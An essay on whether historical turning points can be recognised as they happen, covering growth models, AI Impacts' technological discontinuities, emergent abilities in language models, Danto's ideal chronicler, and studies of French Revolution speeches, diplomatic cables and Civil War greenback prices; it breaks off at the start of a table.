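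Taleb has a stronger case when he writes that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude. Bennett replies that historians have often traced the war's length and scale to things that happened after it began, such as the combatants' growing ambitions. If so, the most perceptive observer in August 1914 could have recognised that a great war had started but could not have foreseen its full consequences, because many of them resulted from later decisions.

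### Whether history would have got there anyway

All these theories assume that an event sent history somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. Collins doubts that this happens often. He cites a survey of 500 books about supposed turning points, of which 32 per cent were about a war or battle and another 25 per cent about an election or other political decision. He suggests that people choose such events because they are dramatic, and then imagine that without them everything would have stayed as it was. He compares this to thinking that if one storm had not blown the leaves off a tree, they would still be there in winter.

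If Hitler had died in the First World War, there might have been no Nazi party, but Collins thinks another authoritarian movement would probably have come from one of the many right-wing paramilitary groups that were merging and looking for a leader in Germany after 1918. He also argues that if Germany had defeated Britain in 1940, its empire would have overreached and decayed as others have. He estimates from a study of changing borders that shifts in the power of states take 30 to 50 years, and that a single event can divert the larger pattern for about that long. Collins calls such events *pseudo-turning points* because they change names, dates and places, but much the same development arrives later or by another route.

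This is a useful corrective, but a lot depends on what counts as a detail. If Germany had conquered Britain and history had taken 40 years to return to its course, someone who was 20 at the time of the conquest would have been 60 by then. And even if Germany was likely to become some kind of dictatorship without Hitler, it does not follow that another dictator would have murdered Europe's Jews. Hitler's rule made a permanent difference to the people he killed and to the countries they lived in.

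Collins also allows that there may be real bottlenecks, where a major change requires several rare conditions to come together. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argues that industrialisation passed through one. If the winds in the English Channel had kept William of Orange's fleet from landing in 1688, Goldstone reasons, England would have lost the political freedom that its scientists and entrepreneurs needed, and the world might still be agrarian. Collins thinks the right combination would eventually have arisen elsewhere, but he does not claim to know how common bottlenecks are, especially in economic history.

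Hewson, who prefers moderate discontinuism to the strong kind, also criticises bumpy theories. Where Collins asks what would have happened without the event, Hewson asks how much existed before it. Marx dated capitalism proper to about the nineteenth century, but Hewson replies that parts of it are much older. He also doubts that any government could have legislated Polanyi's market society into being if people had not already been used to trade and property.

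Michel Foucault is the purest case. He divided the history of Western thought into systems of knowledge separated by ruptures, one of them around 1800, and described the human sciences' idea of "man" as a recent invention. He wrote that he had "left the problem of causes to one side". Hewson complains that the ruptures therefore seem to come from nowhere, and that the Enlightenment in particular has no origins in Foucault's work. This is a fair objection to Foucault's work as an account of how change happens, but it is less damaging to his descriptions, since a historian can show that people thought differently in two periods without being able to explain the difference.

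Hewson's own moderate position has the opposite weakness. Almost every society has both old and new elements, so the position is nearly always true and does not show how large a particular break was. His most telling observation is that Marx, Polanyi and Foucault all thought that what had appeared suddenly would not last. Marx expected capitalism to give way fairly soon, Polanyi thought a self-regulating market could not exist for any length of time, and Foucault suggested in 1966 that "man" might be nearing his end. Capitalism, at least, has lasted much longer than Marx or Polanyi expected, so their skill in recognising past ruptures did not help them judge how near the next one was.

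### Visible events with uncertain futures

If a bumpy theory is right, people should usually notice a break immediately, even if they did not foresee it. Parisians knew at once that the Bastille had fallen. A political cascade is especially hard to miss, because it grows only when people see one another taking part. The exceptions are breaks that begin with something small, such as the first ball drawn from the urn or the transistor's debut, which the New York Times reported on page 46.

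It is much harder to see whether the change will last, because what starts a break is often different from what preserves it. Crowds can bring down a government in weeks, but a new order survives only if armies, officials, businesses and voters come to depend on it, which takes years. In February 2011 crowds in Cairo forced out Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president for almost thirty years. The celebrations that night looked much like those when communist rulers fell in Eastern Europe in 1989, and many observers compared the two. The communist parties never recovered their monopoly of power, but in Egypt the army removed Mubarak's elected successor in July 2013 and took power.

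## Why the same record looks smooth in one measure and abrupt in another

Some of the disagreement between smooth and bumpy theories is about how to measure change rather than what happened. The same record can look smooth or abrupt depending on which quantity people measure, what scale they plot it on and how long a period they cover.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled estimates of the value of the world's annual output from before 10,000 BCE. In 1990 dollars, output was about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The table shows growth before and after 1820, measured in three ways.

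| | 10,000 BCE to 1820 | 1820 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise in yearly output** | $0.74 trillion | $72.9 trillion |
| **Number of doublings** | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| **Average growth per year** | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A linear graph of output looks flat for nearly 12,000 years and then shoots up, because 99 per cent of the rise came after 1820. A logarithmic graph gives every doubling the same height, so more than half of the climb comes before 1820, although the line is still far steeper afterwards. A graph of average growth rates shows a jump of about 45-fold. A graph of only American output per person since 1820 shows no break, with growth averaging 1.7 per cent a year.

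Economists still argue about which scale suits modern growth. They usually assume that productivity grows by a steady percentage, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that it grows by roughly the same amount each year instead. If a worker's output rises by two units every year, growth is 2 per cent when output is 100 and 1 per cent when it is 200. This steady rise looks like a slowdown on a logarithmic graph and a straight line on an ordinary one.

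### Measuring jumps in years

The research group AI Impacts has looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology. It calls a jump in a measured trend a *discontinuity* and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate (AI Impacts, 2015). The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. At the earlier rate of improvement, crossings would not have reached that speed until about 2270, so the flight was a discontinuity of 351 years.

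How abrupt a change looks can depend on how one extends the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the old trend was exponential, doubling every 500 years, the bombs were about 5,600 years ahead of it. If it was linear, they were about 3 million years ahead. AI Impacts, using detailed records, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The jump is enormous either way, but a smaller one can count as a discontinuity under one trend and not the other.

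*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends, though the project's tallies list 38. Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and another five put one ahead by ten to a hundred years. Forty-eight more events beat the best guess by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too short or erratic for Grace to call these clear jumps.

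The researchers picked these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and in 2015 offered bounties for suggestions, so the trends are not a fair sample of technology. About a third had at least one large, clear discontinuity, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress in the average trend. That is evidence against a strongly bumpy theory of technical progress, although a technology's performance isn't the same as its effect on society.

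Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, looks like an abrupt change depends on what is measured. Ships had taken more than a week to carry a message between New York and London, and for a message of 140 characters AI Impacts counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years. But the cable was so slow that a 98-word message took 16 hours, and a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Grace also multiplied the amount of information various media could carry by the distance they could carry it, and found smooth progress.

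With the 1919 flight, two smooth trends combined to produce an abrupt jump in the Atlantic speed record. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, the record reflected years of gradual improvement in a single day. The jump would have astonished anyone following only ships, but someone who also tracked aircraft speed and range could have predicted it. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles.

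### A jump that was not a watershed

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is one of the ten largest jumps. Its designer, the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, made it about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it used British warships for comparison. Measured against them, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

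It was also a commercial failure. Brunel meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its owners never filled its holds, and they sold it in 1864 after years of losses. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable in 1866, but this may not have given it a lasting effect, since other ships had laid the 1858 cable and Grace doubts that the second strictly required such a huge vessel.

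The jump nearly disappears if the trend is treated as a hyperbola. British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have made them infinitely large by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been earlier than that, because the curve reached infinity only about that many years later.

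A large jump can matter little, perhaps because engineers can push one feature of a product a long way if they are willing to sacrifice others. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the earlier record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace's figures are consistent with this explanation. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature, such as the span of a bridge, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less clear ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

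Important changes can also occur without a clear jump in the data. After the printing press was invented, book output doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but AI Impacts could not confidently identify a discontinuity in the number of books or their price. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

Jumps may still be useful warnings that the rate of progress is changing. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a record broken by a wide margin have some reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though that expectation would have been wrong for the *Great Eastern*.

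### Two models of world output

Scholars have fitted both a bumpy and a smooth model to the long history of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats it as a series of economies, each growing at its own steady rate. In its simplest form, his model adds them together:

*Y*(*t*) = *A*₁ × 2^(*t*/*D*₁) + *A*₂ × 2^(*t*/*D*₂) + …

Here *Y* is world output, *t* is time in years, each *A* is the starting size of one of the economies, and each *D* is the time that economy takes to double. In a revision from May 2000, Hanson estimated doubling times of 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming, then 58 for a mode he could not easily name and 15 for industry.

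A fast-growing sector can exist for a long time before it noticeably affects total growth. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, while a new sector of one unit doubles every 15. Total growth starts at about 0.08 per cent a year. After a century it is still below half a per cent, but after two centuries it is above 4 per cent. Total growth rises because the fast sector has become most of the economy, even though each sector still grows at its original rate.

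Roodman's model has no separate stages. Leaving out random shocks, it comes down to one equation:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

The constant *s* scales the growth rate, and *B* measures how strongly that rate depends on the size of the economy. If *B* were zero, the economy would grow at a constant percentage rate. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. The reasoning is that a larger economy can produce more new ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once.

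This equation also describes a hyperbola, so it projects that output will become infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen and takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has recently looked. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968, and the projected date has now passed.

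The two models treat the Industrial Revolution in nearly the opposite way one might expect. Hanson's model consists of distinct eras, yet he needs an extra era to make the change to industry gradual enough. His preferred version combines two economies *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where a large *a* gives a sudden switch and an *a* near zero gives a very slow one. The value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming but only 0.094 for the change to industry, and industry does not overtake the older economy until about 2020.

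Roodman's model is designed to describe continuous acceleration, but it underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution. When he fits it to the whole record and plots output against the years remaining until 2047, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. But that fit includes the data after 1820, so the later growth helps define what counts as normal. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Roodman describes a fairer test. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he updated the model with the data before each date, and he concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably "broke with the past".

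This difference affects whether people can recognise a turning point as it happens, because nobody in 1820 could have drawn the graph that ends in 2047. A change can look minor to a historian who knows the whole curve and still have surprised anyone projecting the curve forward from earlier data.

### The quality of the early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can choose between these models using the figures for early history. He calls most of the data on growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE goes back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost nothing to show that modern growth continued a long-standing acceleration, and he thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

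Different datasets offer little independent confirmation of one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers two datasets on long-run world growth, one by Brad De Long and one begun by Angus Maddison. For early centuries, both rely heavily on population figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For many later dates before 1500, he had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person dipping slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became better off.

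Roodman tested whether errors would change his result. He raised all the figures, then lowered them all, adjusting the less certain ones more. His estimate of *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but less so about errors that make one century look too rich and the next too poor, which are the most likely to create or hide a break.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of Garfinkel's complaint about the data but not his conclusion. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better whether or not it is true, because it has more numbers to adjust, and that it fits poorly after 1500, where the data are more reliable. He concluded that bad early data should leave people closer to their earlier beliefs, which in his case meant continuous acceleration. Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, but wrote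 in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that accelerations in growth "may be best seen as episodic".

The data cannot show whether growth rose steadily or in steps before 1500, and more elaborate equations will not fix that. But Garfinkel himself is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

### When small improvements look like a leap

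Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that produce text, have had a similar argument with much better data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and says that nobody could predict such abilities just by extending the results of smaller models.

A sudden success can come from steady improvement. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model must get every one right, and a mistake at one step doesn't make another more likely. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the 50th power.

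| Accuracy per step | Expected mistakes | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily while the success rate seems to rise suddenly. A small test makes the change look even sharper. A model with a success rate of 0.5 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test, and researchers might conclude that it lacks the ability entirely.

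In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that many emergent abilities came from the choice of metric. They gave arithmetic problems to models from the GPT-3 family. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only perfect answers, but it improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Their formula assumes that errors are independent, which they acknowledged is not really true, but it still roughly matched the published results.

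Later work found that they were partly right, because smoother measures do make many results easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which such measures made several standard tests more than 80 per cent predictable from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric does not explain every case, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of models during training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's general prediction error falls below a certain level, regardless of the metric.

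A smooth total can also hide abrupt changes. Barez and colleagues describe a point early in training when models quickly get better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. The change is obvious in a measure of that skill but appears as only a small bump in the overall error. If a model learns thousands of skills, each one suddenly but at different times, its average performance can still improve smoothly, much as American factories electrified gradually overall while each owner switched abruptly.

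A measure can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. A small model learning a certain kind of arithmetic may memorise its practice problems and fail nearly all new ones for a long time, then suddenly start getting them right. Researchers who examined such models found that the parts that compute the general solution had been forming gradually all along.

So an abrupt change can be real. Someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly gets little use from a model that averages five mistakes, but a lot from one that usually makes none. The success rate is the right measure for that person, and it did jump. Counting mistakes would be a better way to predict the jump.

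### Breaks that survive a change of measure

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across metrics, subsets of the test and wordings of the question, and researchers can identify a mechanism. Claims about historical breaks need similar checks. The claim that the *Great Eastern* was a break fails when the metric changes, because the ship was a huge jump in size but not in anything that shipowners or passengers needed.

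Atomic bombs had far more power for their weight than any plausible trend in earlier explosives would have predicted, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they produced explosions more cheaply. Cost is a reasonable way for a mining company to compare explosives, but a poor way to judge a weapon that lets a single aircraft destroy a city, so the atomic bomb still counts as an abrupt change in military power.

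The rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution holds up best across different measures. It appears in the level of world output, in its logarithm and in its growth rate. Hanson's model can account for it only by adding faster growth modes, and Roodman's model did not predict it. The rise appears even on the scale least favourable to it, which treats steady growth as equal yearly additions to productivity rather than equal percentages. On that scale, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly additions became larger on a few occasions.

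The methods agree much less about when the break came. Philippon dates the increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, while in Hanson's simpler model the faster modes take over in 1730 and 1903.

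## Whether significance can be known in advance: Danto's argument and its tests

Economists can argue about whether a break came in 1730 or 1830 because they know what happened in the two centuries since. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that people need this kind of hindsight to understand their own times, and that philosophers can understand an era only as it is ending. He wrote in 1820 that "the owl of Minerva spreads its wings only with the falling of the dusk", a line Risi and colleagues quote at the start of their study of diplomatic cables. The owl was the bird of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom.

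That is hard to test, since people rarely agree on when an era ends. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the American philosopher Arthur Danto made a narrower claim about single events. He argued that nobody, however well informed, can know an event's historical significance at the time, because it depends on what happens later.

### Narrative sentences and the ideal chronicler

Danto began with a kind of sentence that historians use constantly, which he called a *narrative sentence*. It refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes an event of 1618, but it also refers to the war's end in 1648, because nobody could give the war that name until it had lasted that long. Haddock's *Danto's Dialectic* gives a more recent example, that Margaret Thatcher prompted Argentina to invade the Falkland Islands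 by recalling a warship, the *Endurance*. The statement is about Thatcher's decision, but it would be false if Argentina had not invaded.

Danto then imagined an *ideal chronicler*, who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down immediately. On 23 May 1618 the chronicler would record that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and a secretary out of a castle window, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun. *What did Danto show?*, a paper on the argument, repeats his example of Isaac Newton's birth, which the chronicler could record as the birth of a baby but not as the birth of a famous scientist.

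The argument has four steps:

1. To know an event's historical significance, a person must know how it is connected to certain later events.
2. A statement of that connection is true only if the later events happen.
3. The ideal chronicler knows everything up to the present and nothing about the future.
4. So even the ideal chronicler cannot know an event's significance when it happens.

More information would not remedy the chronicler's ignorance, because the chronicler already has all there is. Danto used this point to defend historians against sceptics, who complained that historians cannot witness the events they write about. He replied that a witness could not know what historians know, because historical knowledge requires knowing what came next. He also used the same point to attack philosophers who claimed to know where history was heading. Immanuel Kant had hoped that nature would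 one day produce someone to discover the laws of history, as Kepler and Newton had discovered those of the planets, but Danto thought no such person could exist.

The chronicler's ignorance of what follows an event is temporary. Haddock points out that a chronicle continued until 1648 will contain both the scene in Prague and the peace treaties, so a reader can connect them. Only the most recent entries lack a known sequel. This is a minor inconvenience for a historian, but anyone trying to recognise a turning point as it happens is always working from those entries.

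Danto noticed that many ordinary descriptions of actions have the same structure. "She rang the bell" is true only if her pull on the rope was followed by a sound, but "She is writing a book" can be true even if she never finishes it. In 1619 a Bohemian could truthfully have said that his country was breaking away from Habsburg rule, although the Habsburgs won it back the next year. Haddock doubts that the ideal chronicle could contain such sentences, because it records only particular events. But people use them all the time, and can recognise that a change is under way without knowing how it will end.

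### What the argument leaves open

Danto's argument rules out certain descriptions of an event at the time, but not a well-founded estimate of what will follow. A diplomat in 1618 could not have known that a thirty-year war had begun, but he could have concluded that a long war was a serious possibility, because the truce between Spain and the Dutch was due to expire in 1621 and the German princes had formed rival Protestant and Catholic alliances.

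Later events make something a watershed. Danto's argument implies that even someone who knew everything known at the time could not be certain that those events would happen. It gives no reason to think that their probability, given that knowledge, is close to zero, or that it is as low for real watersheds as for ordinary events. Recognising a watershed requires a correct judgement and a good reason for it, and a person can have both without being certain.

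Danto tried to show that nobody can know the historical future. One of his arguments was that statements about the future are not yet true, and nobody can know what is not true. Haddock replies that this assumes a disputed view of time. Suppose someone had said on 10 December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falklands. On the rival view, the statement meant that an invasion takes place after that date, which was already true, although nobody could yet have confirmed it.

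Danto also argued that people can falsify predictions about themselves. A general who learned that future historians would date his attack to a Tuesday could attack on Monday instead. Haddock accepts a limited version of this, since a belief that someone could easily make false does not count as knowledge. But no one can easily prevent an eclipse, and no single official can stop a population from ageing. Haddock concludes that Danto found limits to what people can know about the historical future but did not show that they can know nothing about it.

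Historical significance, as Danto used the term, also depends on what later historians care about. On Haddock's reading, an event can lose its significance because historians lose interest in what it led to. Predicting significance therefore means predicting both an event's consequences and historians' future interests. Whether an event was a watershed depends only on its consequences, so it should be somewhat easier to judge. But a researcher who compares people's judgements with historians' choices tests both kinds of prediction at once.

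*What did Danto show?* argues that the problem also arises outside history and is not very important in practice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point about evolution. When a group of animals becomes separated from the rest of its species, a biologist cannot tell whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on what happens over many generations.

The paper also describes how people can miss what is in front of them because they lack the concept needed to recognise it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. They overlooked the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left there. Darwin later wrote that the signs had been as plain as the ruins of a burnt house. The glacier had melted long before, so recognising its traces required no knowledge of the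 future. Darwin and Sedgwick lacked the idea that ice had once filled Welsh valleys. The philosopher Louis Mink thought that missing concepts limit historical knowledge as much as missing facts about the future do.

Someone trying to recognise a turning point may find it easier to acquire a missing concept than to learn the future. They can only estimate the future or wait for it, but someone else may already have the concept. In the 1820s a few people in Switzerland were arguing that glaciers had once reached much further, and one of them might have understood Cwm Idwal immediately.

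*What did Danto show?* concludes that Danto's cases have little practical importance because everyone already knows that some explanations must wait. That is reasonable for historians, who can wait, but less helpful to an investor, a general or a government that has to act now. The paper also says that in these cases, more investigation at the time cannot provide the missing explanation. It is true that investigation cannot provide certainty at that point, but more information can still improve a poor estimate.

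### Speeches that changed a debate

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, developed measures that happen to express Danto's point in mathematical form. They studied 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament, which sat from 1789 to 1791. A computer identified 100 topics, each made up of words that tend to appear together, and described every speech as a mixture of them. The researchers could then calculate how much a speech would surprise someone who expected the same mixture as in another speech:

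surprise = Σ *sᵢ* × log₂(*sᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the share of topic *i* in the speech, *qᵢ* is its share in the comparison speech, and Σ sums over all topics. A speech's *novelty* is its average surprise compared with the speeches just before it. Its *transience* is its average surprise compared with the speeches just after it, so it is high when later speakers drop the new mixture. *Resonance* is novelty minus transience, so a resonant speech departs from what came before and influences what comes after.

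Suppose there are only two topics, taxes and rights. One deputy gives a speech that is 90 per cent about taxes and 10 per cent about rights, and the next deputy divides his time equally between them. The second speech has a novelty of 0.74 relative to the first. If a third deputy also divides his time equally, the second speech has a transience of 0 and a resonance of 0.74. If he instead spends 90 per cent of his time on taxes, the second speech has a transience of 0.74 and a resonance of 0. The second speech's novelty can be measured as soon as it ends, but its resonance cannot be measured until the third speech has been given, because the same second speech can have either value.

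That person could still have made a reasonable guess. Barron and colleagues found that more novel speeches had more resonance on average, but most novel speeches were quickly forgotten, and there were many exceptions to the trend in both directions. The link between novelty and resonance held when they compared each speech with up to about 100 speeches on either side, roughly a day of debate, and faded beyond that. A deputy who heard something new therefore had some reason to expect it to shape the rest of the day, but little reason to expect it to shape the next month.

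Knowing who was speaking would have improved the guess. Maximilien Robespierre and Jérôme Pétion, both radicals, influenced later speeches more than the novelty of their own would predict. So did the conservatives Jean-Sifrein Maury and Jacques de Cazalès, who introduced little that was new and often kept the discussion on the same topics. But the differences were modest, and even Pétion's average resonance was only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than expected.

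Resonance measures a speech's influence on later speeches, not its influence on the country. From about the end of October 1790, the parliament's committees increasingly presented proposals that the other deputies accepted with little discussion. These speeches were very novel but had less resonance than expected, because the debate moved on once the parliament had accepted a proposal. A committee report that became law without debate might still have changed more lives than a speech that deputies argued over at length.

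### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues tested how well people can estimate significance decades ahead. They checked whether the American diplomatic cables that seemed important in the 1970s were the ones government historians later chose for the official record of foreign policy.

To score each cable's importance, two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 markings that seemed to show how important the sender thought a cable was. The label "Cherokee", for example, raised a cable's score because it meant that the president or the secretary of state needed to see it. Labels for administrative or routine business lowered the score. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El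 Salvador.

The researchers also built a computer model to stand in for Danto's ideal chronicler. It used the full text of the cables and thousands of other details, including 500 topics. They trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978, labelled to show which ones historians had chosen, and then tested it on cables from 1979. The table compares its results with those of the diplomats' markings. *Precision* is the share of flagged cables that historians chose, and *recall* is the share of chosen cables that were flagged.

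| 1979 cables | Diplomats' markings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits** | 17 | 27 |
| **False alarms** | 753 | 173 |
| **Misses** | 151 | 141 |
| **Precision** | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| **Recall** | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| **Precision compared with the base rate** | 42 times | 258 times |

Historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables in the test, or about 0.05 per cent. The model did much better than the markings, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Still, about six in seven of the cables it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 141 of the 168 that historians chose.

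These results come from a simple rule of probability:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The markings flagged 10.1 per cent of the chosen cables and 0.23 per cent of the others, so a flag was about 43 times as likely on a chosen cable. Without the markings, the odds that historians had chosen a particular cable were 1 to 1,914. A flag improved them to about 1 to 44. This was strong evidence, but the initial odds were so long that a flagged cable was still unlikely to be one that historians had chosen.

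The same hit and false-alarm rates would have given about 98 per cent precision with 168 unchosen cables and 168 chosen ones, and about 46 per cent with 50 unchosen cables for every chosen one. Risi and colleagues ran tests with different ratios of unchosen to chosen cables, using the best cut-off for each. A combined measure of precision and recall, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 with equal numbers to 0.05 with all the cables. So people may be good at saying which of two events matters more, but still be wrong most of the time when they pick historic events out of everything that happens.

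The markings and the model also picked out mostly different cables. Together they identified 41 of the 168 chosen cables, but only three of those were identified by both. Both missed the remaining cables, about three-quarters of the total.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. The highest-scoring false alarms were nearly all secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Diplomats had good reason to handle such cables carefully, whether or not anything came of the contacts. The model relied more on subject matter. It ranked a report from Baghdad titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 per cent, although the cable was not marked urgent and was widely distributed.

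Among the cables chosen for the official volumes, the model gave one of its lowest scores to a short message about a State Department policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the volumes for those years contain no other cable like it. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. A perceptive official in the 1970s might have expected the policy to change, but would also have had to guess that historians of foreign policy would come to care about it.

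The study's importance score only approximates what diplomats thought, since secrecy and urgency are partly instructions for handling a cable. A single event can also produce many cables, as the Iranian Revolution did, and historians had no need to print them all. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its hits. If those count as correct, 55 per cent of its flags pointed to a subject that historians thought worth including. The researchers say that allowing for such duplicates would improve the model's results without changing the overall picture.

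The historians' choices are an imperfect standard too. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), the sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the research, notes that a few historians chose the cables using their own judgement. They could not have read all two million cables. They may have looked first at papers that had reached senior officials, which would make the markings seem better at predicting significance than they were. A cable can also help document American policy without recording a turning point.

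The model was trained on historians' choices among the cables of 1973 to 1978. Historians made those choices decades later, so nobody in 1979 could have used them, and neither could the ideal chronicler, who knows nothing about the future. The model's results therefore probably overstate what even a brilliant analyst could have done at the time with the same cables.

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Their results show that significance is hard to predict, whereas Danto argued that it cannot be known in advance. His argument would hold however accurate the flags were, even if 99 per cent had been right, because a very good estimate is still not knowledge of the future. The study measured how good people's estimates were, a question Danto's argument leaves open.

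The study's results for individual cables may also understate how well diplomats recognised large events. Officials who sent urgent cables about the Iranian Revolution had identified something important, even if historians later printed someone else's account of it. Eight of the top ten is an impressive result, but it shows only that what alarmed diplomats most was usually important, not how many important developments they missed because the early signs were less dramatic.

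A surge in diplomatic messages does not by itself show that an event is significant, because routine meetings can also produce one. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents*, Gao, Goetz and colleagues (2017) looked for bursts of State Department messages on particular subjects. They found surges during the Cyprus coup of July 1974 and the fall of Saigon in April 1975, but also every year when the United Nations General Assembly met.

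How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the flags are for. Scientific American reports that, with a different cut-off, the model could discard 96 per cent of the cables and keep 80 per cent of those the historians chose. That would save an archivist a lot of reading. But if the model did equally well on the 1979 cables, about 13,000 would remain, and only about 1 per cent of them would be ones that historians chose, which is too few for a newspaper to rely on the flags to announce turning points.

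### Turning points in market prices

Market prices are another record of what people thought at the time. Traders lose money if they are wrong, and nobody can revise yesterday's price after learning what happened next. Prices also reflect how likely traders think different outcomes are, so they can show whether an event changed those estimates even when traders were far from certain.

*Turning Points in the Civil War* (Willard, Guinnane and Rosen, 1996) uses the price of greenbacks, the paper money that the Union government began issuing in 1862. Holders could not exchange greenbacks for gold at the Treasury, but most expected to be able to after the war. A longer, more expensive war made it less likely that the government would redeem them at full value. Traders in New York bought and sold greenbacks for gold every day, so the price followed their expectations about the war.

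The economists did not start with a list of famous battles. They searched for dates when the average price shifted and stayed at its new level for at least 50 trading days. In simplified form, their equation was:

ln *p*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁ ln *p*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*₁₂ ln *p*ₜ₋₁₂ + *c* × *D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the gold price of a greenback on day *t*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The terms with *b* predict the price from the previous twelve trading days, and *e*ₜ is random variation. *D*ₜ is 0 before a possible turning point and 1 from that date on, so *c* measures the shift. The economists tried one date after another and kept those for which the shift improved the equation most. They found seven such dates during the war.

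| Date | Shift | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
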